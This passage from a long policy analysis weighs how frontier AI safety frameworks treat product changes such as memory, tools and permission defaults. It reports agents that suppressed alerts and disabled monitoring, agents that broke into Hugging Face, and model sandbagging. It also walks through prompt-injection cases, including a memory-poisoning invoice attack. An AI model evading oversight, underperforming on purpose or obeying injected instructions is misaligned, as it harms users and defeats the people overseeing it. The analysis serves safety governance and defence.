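California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. An earlier version of xAI's framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), cites SB 53 as a law it complies with. OpenAI treats its Model Reports as the reports that SB 53 requires and also publishes details in system cards.

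It isn't obvious whether a new feature makes an existing model "substantially modified". It might not, because the law is about models, and OpenAI notes that its legal framework, unlike its Preparedness Framework, depends on compute thresholds. Memory and background execution add nothing to a model's training compute. But a customer might well say that an assistant that now works overnight has been substantially modified.

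Google's framework uses almost the same phrase as the California statute, and the GovAI post says the new text makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory duties. If Google's test reflects how it reads the statute, a modification is substantial only when it makes the model materially more capable and that improvement could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. Few memory features would meet that test. However, this is one company's working definition, and a court could interpret the statute more broadly.

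### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices and the July breach of Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second asks the court to treat the company's alleged conduct as a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, and any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct.

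The reports by IBTimes UK, the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) and AFP (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026) mention no allegation that OpenAI breached a published safety framework or SB 53, or that it failed to review a changed deployment. The complaint is 31 pages long, so it may contain points the reports left out.

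The deception claim comes closest to covering product changes. According to the Associated Press, Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. A published framework is a safety promise, so the state could perhaps use one as evidence. But most of the alleged conduct concerns experimental models in training and testing, not adding features to a product customers already have. For instance, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office blames the breach on poor oversight and a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", and alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous.

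One allegation does concern models in ordinary use. Bonta points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to the Associated Press, he cites this as evidence of poor control over the models and doesn't tie it to any new tool or permission.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the breach and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

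### One product change under every framework

Suppose a company reviewed a model in January, testing it with good tools, and found it below every capability threshold. In February the company adds two features to its own assistant, which can now keep notes between sessions and start tasks on a schedule while the user is away. The weights are the same, and the features don't noticeably improve the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

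In the table, "discretionary" means that a review depends on staff judgement or that the company says only that it may do one. "Not mentioned" means that the framework's triggers don't cover this kind of change.

| Framework | Review when the features launch | Later review on a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Discretionary: staff decide whether the earlier reports still apply | None |
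| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Discretionary: staff decide whether the features materially increase risk | Staff decide every six months whether to update the report, and can decline if capabilities haven't changed |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Not mentioned: a significantly more capable model triggers the off-cycle assessment | Required: a Risk Report every three to six months |
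| Google DeepMind | Not mentioned | None, except for models that reach the stealth threshold |
| Meta | Discretionary: staff decide whether the change is material | None for the product |
| Microsoft | Discretionary: staff decide whether the risk profile has materially changed | Required: screening at least every six months |
| xAI | Discretionary: the company "may" run a smaller evaluation | Required: a full assessment at least once a year |
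| Amazon | Unclear: depends on whether Amazon counts the features as a release | None in Amazon's description |

No company in the table clearly has to review the two features before customers get them. The next scheduled review is at most about six months away at Anthropic and Microsoft, and at most a year away at xAI.

A required review may still overlook the features. Microsoft's screening would rerun its benchmarks on the model and, in this example, produce roughly the same results as before. Anthropic can choose whether to discuss the change in its next Risk Report. xAI's yearly assessment could also cover the overnight schedule, because its evaluations may examine affordances.

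The result changes if the notes make the model more dangerous, for example by letting it finish a long cyberattack that it used to abandon halfway. Meta would then have to produce a new preparedness report, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would apply if the model could plausibly reach the High threshold. Microsoft would have good reason to repeat its deeper assessment. xAI's smaller evaluation would still be optional, and Google's duty would depend on whether it counted the same weights with new software as a new version of the model. But someone would first have to discover the improvement, and neither OpenAI nor xAI commits to running its lighter evaluations when it launches a feature.

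## The case for testing the model once, with strong tools and a safety margin

If a developer has tested a model with better tools than any of its products will have, it has little reason to repeat the capability test for each product or new feature. On this view, a model that can't carry out a serious cyberattack with its refusals removed, a full set of hacking tools and the best available scaffold won't manage one inside a chat assistant that has just gained a memory feature.

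This approach saves a lot of work. A company may change its products every week, but in-depth tests of a model near a threshold can take a few days to a couple of weeks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Realistic attack simulations use so many resources that developers may be unable to run them for every model, let alone every feature.

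Testing the model with strong tools may also catch more risks than testing only finished products. If a company sells direct access to its model, an attacker can bypass the company's app and build a scaffold better suited to the attack. A company that tested only its finished products could miss that risk.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a developer measures a dangerous capability on a single scale, and its framework sets a threshold, T, on that scale. The argument then goes:

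1. Any product built on the model is a scaffold around the same weights, so it can't score higher than the best scaffold that exists at the time.
2. The developer tests the model with refusals removed, strong tools and the best scaffold it can find. The model scores S.
3. The developer adds a safety margin, M, wide enough to cover any better scaffold that people build before the next review.
4. S + M is still below T.
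5. A model below the threshold can't contribute much to the severe harms that the framework covers.

If all five are true, no product built on the model before the next review will reach the threshold. The condition on the margin is:

S + M ≥ B

where B is the highest score that any scaffold will reach before the next review. The developer measures S and chooses M, but it has to forecast B.

Google DeepMind relies on something like the fifth step. If its assessment finds that a model has reached none of its capability levels, the company considers the model acceptable to deploy, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious harm. This step is open to doubt if wide access to a model can cause severe harm even when the model isn't very capable, but the other steps also have problems.

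### An example with numbers

For example, a company might test its model on 100 hacking tasks, with the threshold at 60 solved. On 1 January it runs the test with the best scaffold it can find, and the model solves 40. The company sets a safety margin of 15 tasks and schedules the next review for 1 July. Since 40 + 15 = 55, below the threshold of 60, it clears the model.

The company's assistant, which runs the same model with fewer tools, solves 25 tasks. In March the company adds memory and a browser, and the assistant's score rises to 33. Customers would notice the improvement, but it doesn't affect the safety case, because the model had already solved 40 tasks in the January test.

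Meanwhile, people elsewhere keep building better scaffolds. If the best score rises by two tasks a month, it will reach 52 by 1 July, which is still below 55, so the margin holds.

If the best scaffold improves by four tasks a month instead, it will solve 64 by 1 July. The margin runs out in late April, and the model crosses the threshold at the start of June, a month before the company is due to test it again. If the company put that scaffold into its assistant in June, it would be selling a product above the threshold without a new test.

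A wider margin would have prevented this, but to cover a gain of 24 tasks, the company would have had to treat the model as dangerous in January, when it could solve only 40. Alternatively, the company could have reviewed the model every three months with a margin of 12. The April test would have given a score of 52, or 64 with the margin added, so the company would have had to strengthen its safeguards two months before the model crossed the threshold. "Testing once" therefore has to mean once per review period, and a longer period requires a wider margin.

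### What developers promise about elicitation and margins

OpenAI makes the clearest promise about strong tests. It uses a low-refusal model and the "best presently-available scaffolds" to approximate the "full capability" its assumed attacker could extract. It also adjusts the test to the access outsiders will have, so if it plans to release a model's weights, it may fine-tune the model for the test.

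A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology if someone can connect it to tools and equipment and it then completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI can't test for this properly in a chat window without tools.

OpenAI is vaguer about the margin. It says it accounts for uncertainty in its tests, but its rules for evaluations don't specify how much room to leave below a threshold or how long a result should remain valid.

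Anthropic was more explicit about the margin in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025 and has since been replaced. To clear a model, staff had to show it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", such as fine-tuning or a better scaffold. Anthropic counted an enhancement as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure.

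Anthropic's staff tested versions of the model without safety training, because attackers might get around its refusals or steal the weights. They also had to forecast how much results would improve before the next full round of tests, and to leave a safety margin in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products. If they couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it, so uncertainty counted against deployment.

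The definition of "widely accessible" leaves a gap, though, because Anthropic's own product teams have confidential information and can build as much custom infrastructure as they like. A margin sized for a moderately resourced group might not cover the company's next flagship agent. The first step of the argument still holds, since the agent can't outperform the best existing scaffold, but the agent may itself be that scaffold.

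Google DeepMind builds its margin into "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next full assessment. In the example above, a threshold of 60 and a margin of 15 would put the alert threshold at 45. Besides scaffolding, Google's tests include extra inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. If faster progress makes the "safety buffer" too small, the company may test more often or change the alert thresholds.

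The company may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the real danger level. This could sensibly correct a badly calibrated test. But it also lets the company shrink the safety margin just when it would otherwise have had to act, so a lot depends on who decides.

Under the first version of the framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and the buffer had to cover the gap between tests. The current version keeps the buffer but has no general timetable. That makes the buffer much harder to set, because nobody can estimate how far scaffolds will improve before the next review without knowing when it will be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the same problem. Companies that reassess on a schedule, such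 as Microsoft, at least know how many months their buffer has to cover.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving "buffer room for technique improvement", treating results as valid for a limited time, or both. It also comes close to saying that many features need no new test. According to the Forum, basic computer use or a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) might not require more testing if it lets attackers do little that they couldn't already do by other methods. But abilities that could help with laboratory work on biological weapons might deserve a thorough assessment, even in a model that scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

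### When a better scaffold comes along

Nobody can test a model with a scaffold that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI accepts this, which is why it calls a one-time result "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This looks like a serious concession, because the case for testing only once depends on the result being a ceiling.

OpenAI's admission rules out a margin of zero, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the ceiling is supposed to be S + M, not S. Deciding how large the margin should be is harder, because developers have little evidence to guide them. Anthropic described its forecasts as informal and wrote that estimating the effects of later modifications was "very difficult given the state of research today". Measured gains from past scaffolds can help, but the margin has to cover the best scaffold that anyone will build, so a single unusually good one can exceed it even if the average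 improvement is small.

The best reply is to watch for better elicitation methods and test again when they appear. OpenAI promises to monitor new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". Suppose the company in the example, where scaffolds improve by four tasks a month, reran its test every month with the best public scaffold. On 1 May it would find a score of 56, see that the margin had run out and still have a month to act before the model reached 60. This monitoring could take fairly little work, since the company would need to rerun only the tests that a new scaffold was likely to affect. But it wouldn't reveal a scaffold that a criminal group or a rival company kept secret.

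A company that monitors for better scaffolds can't easily ignore its own product launches, because sometimes the new product is the better scaffold. Before each launch, the company should at least check whether the product's scaffold is better than the one it used in the test. If it isn't, the old result still applies. This check is much less work than a full capability test, but the company can't skip it by assuming that its products have weaker scaffolds than its tests.

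### When the test finds too little

The measured score may also be too low from the start, because testers failed to get the most out of existing scaffolds. In the example, suppose the best existing scaffold could have solved 50 tasks in January, but the testers set it up badly and got 40. Even at the slower rate of two tasks a month, the model could solve 62 by July. The testers' mistake would have used up most of the company's margin, leaving too little for later progress.

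Anthropic's first-year lapses in elicitation show that this worry isn't far-fetched. Google DeepMind accepts that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than its own assessors do, except in AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to try much harder than Google already does. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what realistic attackers would achieve, which is reasonable but requires a good guess about the attackers.

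Attackers may also combine models. The Forum gives the example of pairing a model that is good at generating ideas with one that is good at implementing them. Each could fail a test alone, but the two could succeed together. The first step of the argument is about scaffolds around a single set of weights, so it doesn't cover such a system.

A capable model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI suggests finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else replacing the measured score with a cautious upper estimate. The second option is another safety margin, and a developer would have to notice the sandbagging to know that it should add one.

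Outsiders have trouble judging whether a test was strong enough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a set of reporting criteria called STREAM. None of the reports gave full details of how the developer had elicited the model's capabilities, or concrete conditions under which the report's conclusions would be wrong. Developers may have good reasons to withhold some details of tests related to weapons, but the argument for testing once depends so heavily on that one test that outsiders need more than a developer's statement that it used strong scaffolds.

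Stronger tests also need better containment, because a developer that wants to learn the most a model can do has to create a more dangerous version of it. OpenAI disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced refusals on cyber tasks.

### Safeguards that depend on the product

Even a perfect capability test can't show whether a product's safeguards work. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and the company deploys it with a filter that scans users' messages for dangerous requests. If the company then adds memory that carries over between sessions, someone could spread a request over several sessions so that no single message looks alarming. The model's maximum capability hasn't changed, but the filter may now miss requests that it used to catch.

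The Frontier Model Forum treats the two kinds of test differently. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing safeguards after fine-tuning and again in several circumstances, including when "a new tool is added" or when a developer integrates the model into a broader system. The industry's guidance therefore supports retesting safeguards after some product changes.

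Someone who favours testing the model once can accept this and still hold their main claim, that features don't need new *capability* tests. Accepting it changes little for a model well below every threshold, because the framework doesn't require special safeguards for that model anyway. It matters much more for a model like OpenAI's Astra, which the company has already placed above its highest cybersecurity threshold. Another cyber capability test before each new feature would add little, since OpenAI already knows that the model is dangerous with the right tools. The company needs to know whether the safeguards still hold once the feature is in place, which the original capability test can't show.

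## The case for leaving product features to ordinary product review

Most problems with a new memory or browser feature are familiar ones, such as leaking private data, buying the wrong thing or deleting a file. Software companies already have security, privacy and product-safety teams that handle these problems and can keep pace with software releases. Advocates of a division of labour think these teams should review product features, and that companies should reserve their safety frameworks for the gravest harms.

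Part of the case for ordinary product review is that few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and they would have less time for that work if they had to approve every calendar integration. Product review also needs different evidence. A capability test shows whether a system can do something dangerous at all, but a product team needs to know how often a feature fails, how much damage each failure does and whether the company can undo it.

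### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI set a high bar for the Preparedness Framework so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to its other safety measures. It tracks a risk most closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable in the same way with older tools), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A mistaken purchase fails at least two of these tests, because it isn't severe in OpenAI's sense and people made mistaken purchases long before AI agents existed.

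Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "only one part of our overall approach to safety". The policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and it doesn't want to expand the scaling policy to cover all its obligations.

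OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections as product risks of the browser agent, separately from the agent's scores under the Preparedness Framework. Operator scored "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories. Less than three months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it didn't fit the new criteria. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Operator's highest-scoring category therefore left the framework without any change to the product, which shows that the line between framework review and ordinary review is partly the company's choice.

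### What a product review involves

A product review usually starts with threat modelling, where staff work out how a feature could fail or be attacked. Microsoft (2025) assumes that any input its browser agent receives from an untrusted source may contain unsafe instructions. It then tries to detect when the agent departs from the user's request, and limits the data the agent can access and the actions it can take, which reduces the damage even when detection fails.

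In ordinary product review, red-teamers attack the product, and the company adds safeguards and releases it to a small group before everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the agent refused some high-risk tasks and asked for confirmation before critical actions, while monitoring systems looked for threats. When OpenAI gave Operator a newer model, it repeated the confirmation test and reported that the agent asked for confirmation 94% of the time, up from 92%, and for every financial transaction in the test. Staff also checked nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and judged the remaining risk to be low. Nine scenarios is a small sample, but a company can repeat a check of that size with every release.

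Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of product review across a whole company. Microsoft reports reviewing nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, or almost 50 a week. About 30% of them involved agents. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and the company's rules then assign a risk level and matching requirements. No company could put 50 features a week through capability tests that each take several days or more.

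Microsoft gives some products a further "Sensitive Use" review, and it carried out more than 450 of these in the same year. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A product can meet these criteria without a new or more capable model. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* describes how the memory feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant, went through this review, although the company's six-monthly capability screening would probably miss that kind of change. Microsoft's entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes its sensitive-use rules separately from its framework for frontier models.

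Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for office workers, also needed a Sensitive Use review. The main risks Microsoft identified included prompt injection, inaccurate work and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its rules). The product team built its own tests for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission, and it can't open files that the user couldn't open. Microsoft offered Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and released it generally in June.

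A staged release gives a company time to find problems its tests missed. The team behind the agent that answers customers' questions on Microsoft's own websites kept the ability to pause or reverse each stage of the rollout, and it halts deployment if automated test results fall below a set standard.

### Anthropic's tests of its browser agent

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that an agent follows them instead of its user's request. Anthropic has published a series of tests measuring how often this works against its browser agent, so readers can follow one product through a year of changes.

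Claude for Chrome began as a pilot for 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, staff first ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, letting the agent act largely without asking. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one, a fake security message led the agent to delete the user's emails.

Anthropic then rewrote the model's standing instructions, blocked categories of website such as financial services, and began testing automated classifiers to detect suspicious content. The attack success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

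Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to see how releasing such an agent without completely reliable protection could be a good idea. Anthropic agreed that the agent wasn't ready for general release and limited the pilot for that reason, but it never promised to wait for completely reliable protection.

By November, Anthropic had a harder test, in which an adaptive automated attacker got 100 attempts in each environment. Against the older Sonnet 4 model, 10.7% of attacks succeeded with the original safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones, so the product team had stopped most of the successful attacks without training a new model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the rate was 1.4%. Anthropic warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk, but it opened the agent to everyone on its Max subscription plan.

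In August 2026 the company released the agent on all its paid plans and changed its permission defaults. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the agent no longer needs the user's approval for every action. A classifier checks each action against the user's request and approves those it rates as safe, unless the user turns this off. This is one of the four kinds of product change that need no new model, and Anthropic supported it with product-level tests. (Whether such products also had a framework review is a separate question.)

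Anthropic had retired its first test by then because none of its attacks worked on the newest models, even without extra safeguards. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without the added safeguards | Attacks that succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, adaptive attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
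| August 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with safeguards from November 2025 |
| August 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with safeguards from 2026 |

The two results for Opus 4.5 show that a low score depends heavily on which attacks the testers know about. With the best safeguards of November 2025, 1.4% of the attacks Anthropic was using at the time succeeded, compared with 16.7% of the stronger ones it used later. So someone may yet find attacks that work on Opus 5. The same caution applies to the claim on one of Anthropic's help pages that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed less than 0.08% of the time, because that test combined techniques already known to work.

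But these results also support leaving product features to product review. When a new attack works, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and improve its safeguards. Product teams can do this continuously, without waiting for the next framework review.

Product reviewers can also accept a failure rate that would be intolerable for a catastrophic risk. If 10,000 attacks reached an agent that fell for 1.4% of them, 140 would succeed. A company might reasonably accept this if each successful attack deleted a few recoverable emails, but not if each could cause a disaster. The division-of-labour view therefore depends on product features causing only limited harm, which is disputed.

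### OpenAI's repairs to Atlas

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. In one mode, the agent worked without the user's account credentials. Another mode required the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites. Fortune (2025) reported that month that several people had already posted successful prompt injections against Atlas.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searched for such attacks by training a language model as an attacker and rewarding it for attacks that worked. The attacker proposed an injection, and a simulator returned a record of how the Atlas agent would respond, including reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show outsiders. The attacker could then revise the injection several times before settling on a final version.

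This system found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model to resist the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users. An ordinary security fix can therefore include new weights, and a full framework review of every such fix would delay changes that make the product safer.

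OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave, which makes a rival browser, had found that the problem affects all AI-powered browsers.

Later results suggest that an attack's route greatly affects whether it succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that few attacks on GPT-5.6 worked when testers sent them directly through chat, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools and outside content, as they would for a browser agent.

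### Who checks the product reviewers

Companies don't publish most of the criteria they use in these reviews, and usually no outside body confirms the results. Microsoft publishes its criteria for starting a Sensitive Use review, but its account of Copilot Cowork says only that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, with no success rates or pass mark. The number of reviews also doesn't show how many releases Microsoft delayed or stopped.

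Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its browser agent, but it chooses the attacks and decides which results are good enough. It did not specify a rate that would have stopped a release in any of its three announcements about the agent. The frameworks also leave a lot to judgement, but they set out capability thresholds in advance, and OpenAI's includes a promise to publish results for major deployments, which doesn't apply to features left to ordinary review.

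Defenders of ordinary review can reply that companies also face pressure from their customers. A customer whose agent deletes their files will probably notice, knows which company supplied the agent, and can complain, cancel or perhaps sue. These remedies would help little after a catastrophe, which is a good reason to treat catastrophic and ordinary harms differently. But it is unclear how far courts will hold developers liable for an agent's mistakes.

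There is better evidence that security disclosure works. In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one case, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft's own reviews had missed the flaw, and customers were already using the product when the researchers found it. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

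Contracts give business customers some influence as well. Microsoft reports that organisations in regulated sectors expect assurance from their AI suppliers, and Anthropic lets company administrators restrict its browser agent to approved sites. Individual subscribers have less bargaining power. A person who receives a harmful email from someone else's agent may have no contract with the developer.

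None of this pressure helps when the company sends a feature to the wrong reviewers. For example, a privacy team might approve a memory feature without knowing that it weakens the model's biological weapons filter. A short questionnaire like Microsoft's could catch some of these cases. Product teams could state whether a feature changes any tool, permission or memory limit that the latest safeguards assessment relied on, and a "yes" would send the feature to the framework team. Most features would stay in ordinary review, and product staff would only have to answer factual questions about access, which they can do much more reliably than estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

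## The case for reviewing the whole system, with its tools, memory and permissions

A language model can do nothing until someone connects it to something else. Two products that run the same weights can therefore pose very different risks, so critics of testing models alone argue that developers should assess the connected system. The blog essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the extreme example of a program that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". This restriction leaves the model almost no way to do harm, however capable it is.

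Some people who share this starting point doubt that testing models can settle many safety questions, while others want developers to keep testing models and also review tools, memory and permissions.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about testing models

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the more sceptical case. Their first example is phishing. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the page it links to, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They think biological weapons raise the same problem, because most of the questions an attacker needs to ask are ordinary questions about biology.

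"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, concludes that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. Any model can be misused, so red-teaming can't show that one is safe from misuse, but it can give early warning of what attackers are now able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also want outsiders to lead red-teaming. Developers have a reason not to build the best hacking system they can, because they might discover that their model is useful to criminals and have no way to prevent that.

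Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives little support for a framework review of every new feature. If misuse depends on facts that only an email provider can see, a developer could miss it even when reviewing the whole product. They also write mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection, the problems that memory and tools most obviously make worse.

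Their claim that looking at a model alone can answer only a few safety questions also seems too strong now. In 2024 they could cite their own finding that open models added little risk when used to automate the discovery of software flaws. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The rating assumes the right tools and access, but no earlier OpenAI model had received it, so testing the model did reveal something important. Cullen (2024) had already replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help.

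### Affordances as the unit of review

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, want to extend review instead. The authors, from the London organisation Apollo Research, focus on extreme risks and distinguish between three sets of capabilities:

- *Contextual* capabilities are what a system could do right now with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with any further affordances it could obtain from its current position.
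- *Absolute* capabilities are everything it could do if someone gave it any affordances at all.

For example, if a model can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator, addition is a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

If A is the set of affordances a system has, the three sets fit inside one another:

contextual(A) ⊆ reachable(A) ⊆ absolute

When a company adds a tool, A grows, and the first two sets can grow with it. The absolute set doesn't depend on A, so it stays the same. A capability test with strong tools is meant to measure the absolute set, so it can give the same result before and after a launch that greatly expands what the product can do.

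A developer who favours testing once can correctly argue that a model's affordances don't matter if it could do nothing dangerous with any set of them. Sharkey and colleagues keep capability tests in their scheme. But affordances matter more once the model could do something dangerous in the right setting, so Sharkey and colleagues want auditing to increase with both absolute capabilities and affordances.

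They also warn against relying on confinement alone. A very capable system that could communicate only through a terminal might persuade the researchers using it to give it internet access. Such a system would have small contextual capabilities but large reachable ones. The hot dog program is safe only because its outputs are too narrow to persuade anyone.

Their central recommendation is to audit any proposed change to a system's affordances, with a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. These affordances include plugins, scaffolding and guardrails, as well as the number of people the system interacts with.

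They treat prompts and databases differently, because text can teach a model something new. If a company put the manual for a hacking program into a model's standing instructions, the system might become able to hack, which would enlarge the absolute set even though the weights are the same. They recommend a new audit whenever a developer changes a database that the model draws on. A developer can audit a fixed database once, but has to keep auditing one that the system builds as it runs. A chat assistant's memory is more like the second kind, since every conversation can add to it.

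### Newer versions of the argument

Similar arguments have since appeared in debates about regulation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called models "a decidedly suboptimal regulatory target" because the capabilities and risks of powerful systems increasingly come from their scaffolding and the computing power used to run them, as well as the models. It didn't consider rules about particular uses an easy alternative, since they can burden developers just as much.

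Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers will find it harder to predict before release what people can do with a model. They use "non-model gains" to mean improvements that don't come from the base model, such as those from running a model for longer on each problem, building a better scaffold, or combining the model with restricted assets such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep watching for these gains after deployment, and want some governance of systems, companies and agents to complement the review of models.

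Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose own framework calls for reassessing models mainly after further training. The paper doesn't commit the company to anything, but it shows that people inside a major developer see limits in that approach.

But Goemans and colleagues are mostly concerned with gains in capability, while Sharkey and colleagues are also concerned with access. If a company lets an agent act without asking permission, the agent gains no new skill. The 2026 paper covers this only in a short discussion of how much people delegate to agents, which notes that unsupervised agents may fail in ways that tests of a single model can't show.

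### How product changes add risk to the same model

Suppose an agent takes *n* actions a day and makes a harmful mistake in a proportion *p* of them. The user or a monitor stops a proportion *c* of those mistakes before they do damage. The expected number of mistakes that get through each day is:

n × p × (1 − c)

A better model mainly lowers *p*. Product changes can raise *n*, lower *c* or make each mistake more costly.

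Background execution raises *n* and often lowers *c*. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a day with its user watching, makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 actions, and the user catches 80% of them. About 0.01 mistakes a day go uncaught, or one every 100 days. If the company adds an overnight mode in which the agent takes 500 actions with nobody watching, 0.5 mistakes a night go uncaught, or one every two days. The same model now makes 50 times as many uncaught mistakes, because it takes ten times as many actions and the share of mistakes that go uncaught is five times as large.

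Permission defaults affect *c*, because an approval request gives the user a chance to refuse. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that an advanced agent might have to ask before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself. Developers have instead been reducing approval requests in some products. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, so the agent no longer has to ask about each step.

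Asking users for fewer approvals by default doesn't always make a product more dangerous. People who see dozens of requests a day may approve them without reading. If such a user catches 30% of mistakes and an automatic check would catch 90%, seven times as many mistakes get through when the user does the checking. A developer can find this out only by testing the product with its approval settings, since testing the model alone doesn't measure the share of mistakes that the user or the automatic check catches.

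Tools change how much harm a mistake does, because the scaffold runs a wrong command that a person might have caught first. Many tools also bring in text from strangers, which exposes the agent to prompt injection.

Memory is harder to fit into the formula, because it links one mistake to the next. An attack might work like this:

1. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send invoices to a new address.
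2. The agent saves a note that invoices go to that address.
3. A week later, the scaffold puts the note into the prompt for a new task.
4. The model treats the note as the user's own preference and sends an invoice to the attacker.

The fourth step works because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell which parts came from someone it should obey (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Saving the note makes this worse, because the model no longer sees the page the note came from, which might have aroused suspicion. An honest error can persist in the same way. Testers who clear the agent's memory before every trial will never see the fourth step.

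### Three features that are dangerous together

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails, because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to reach the model, or no way to get the data out.

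Suppose a company sells an assistant for office workers and adds three features over five months, with no change to the model:

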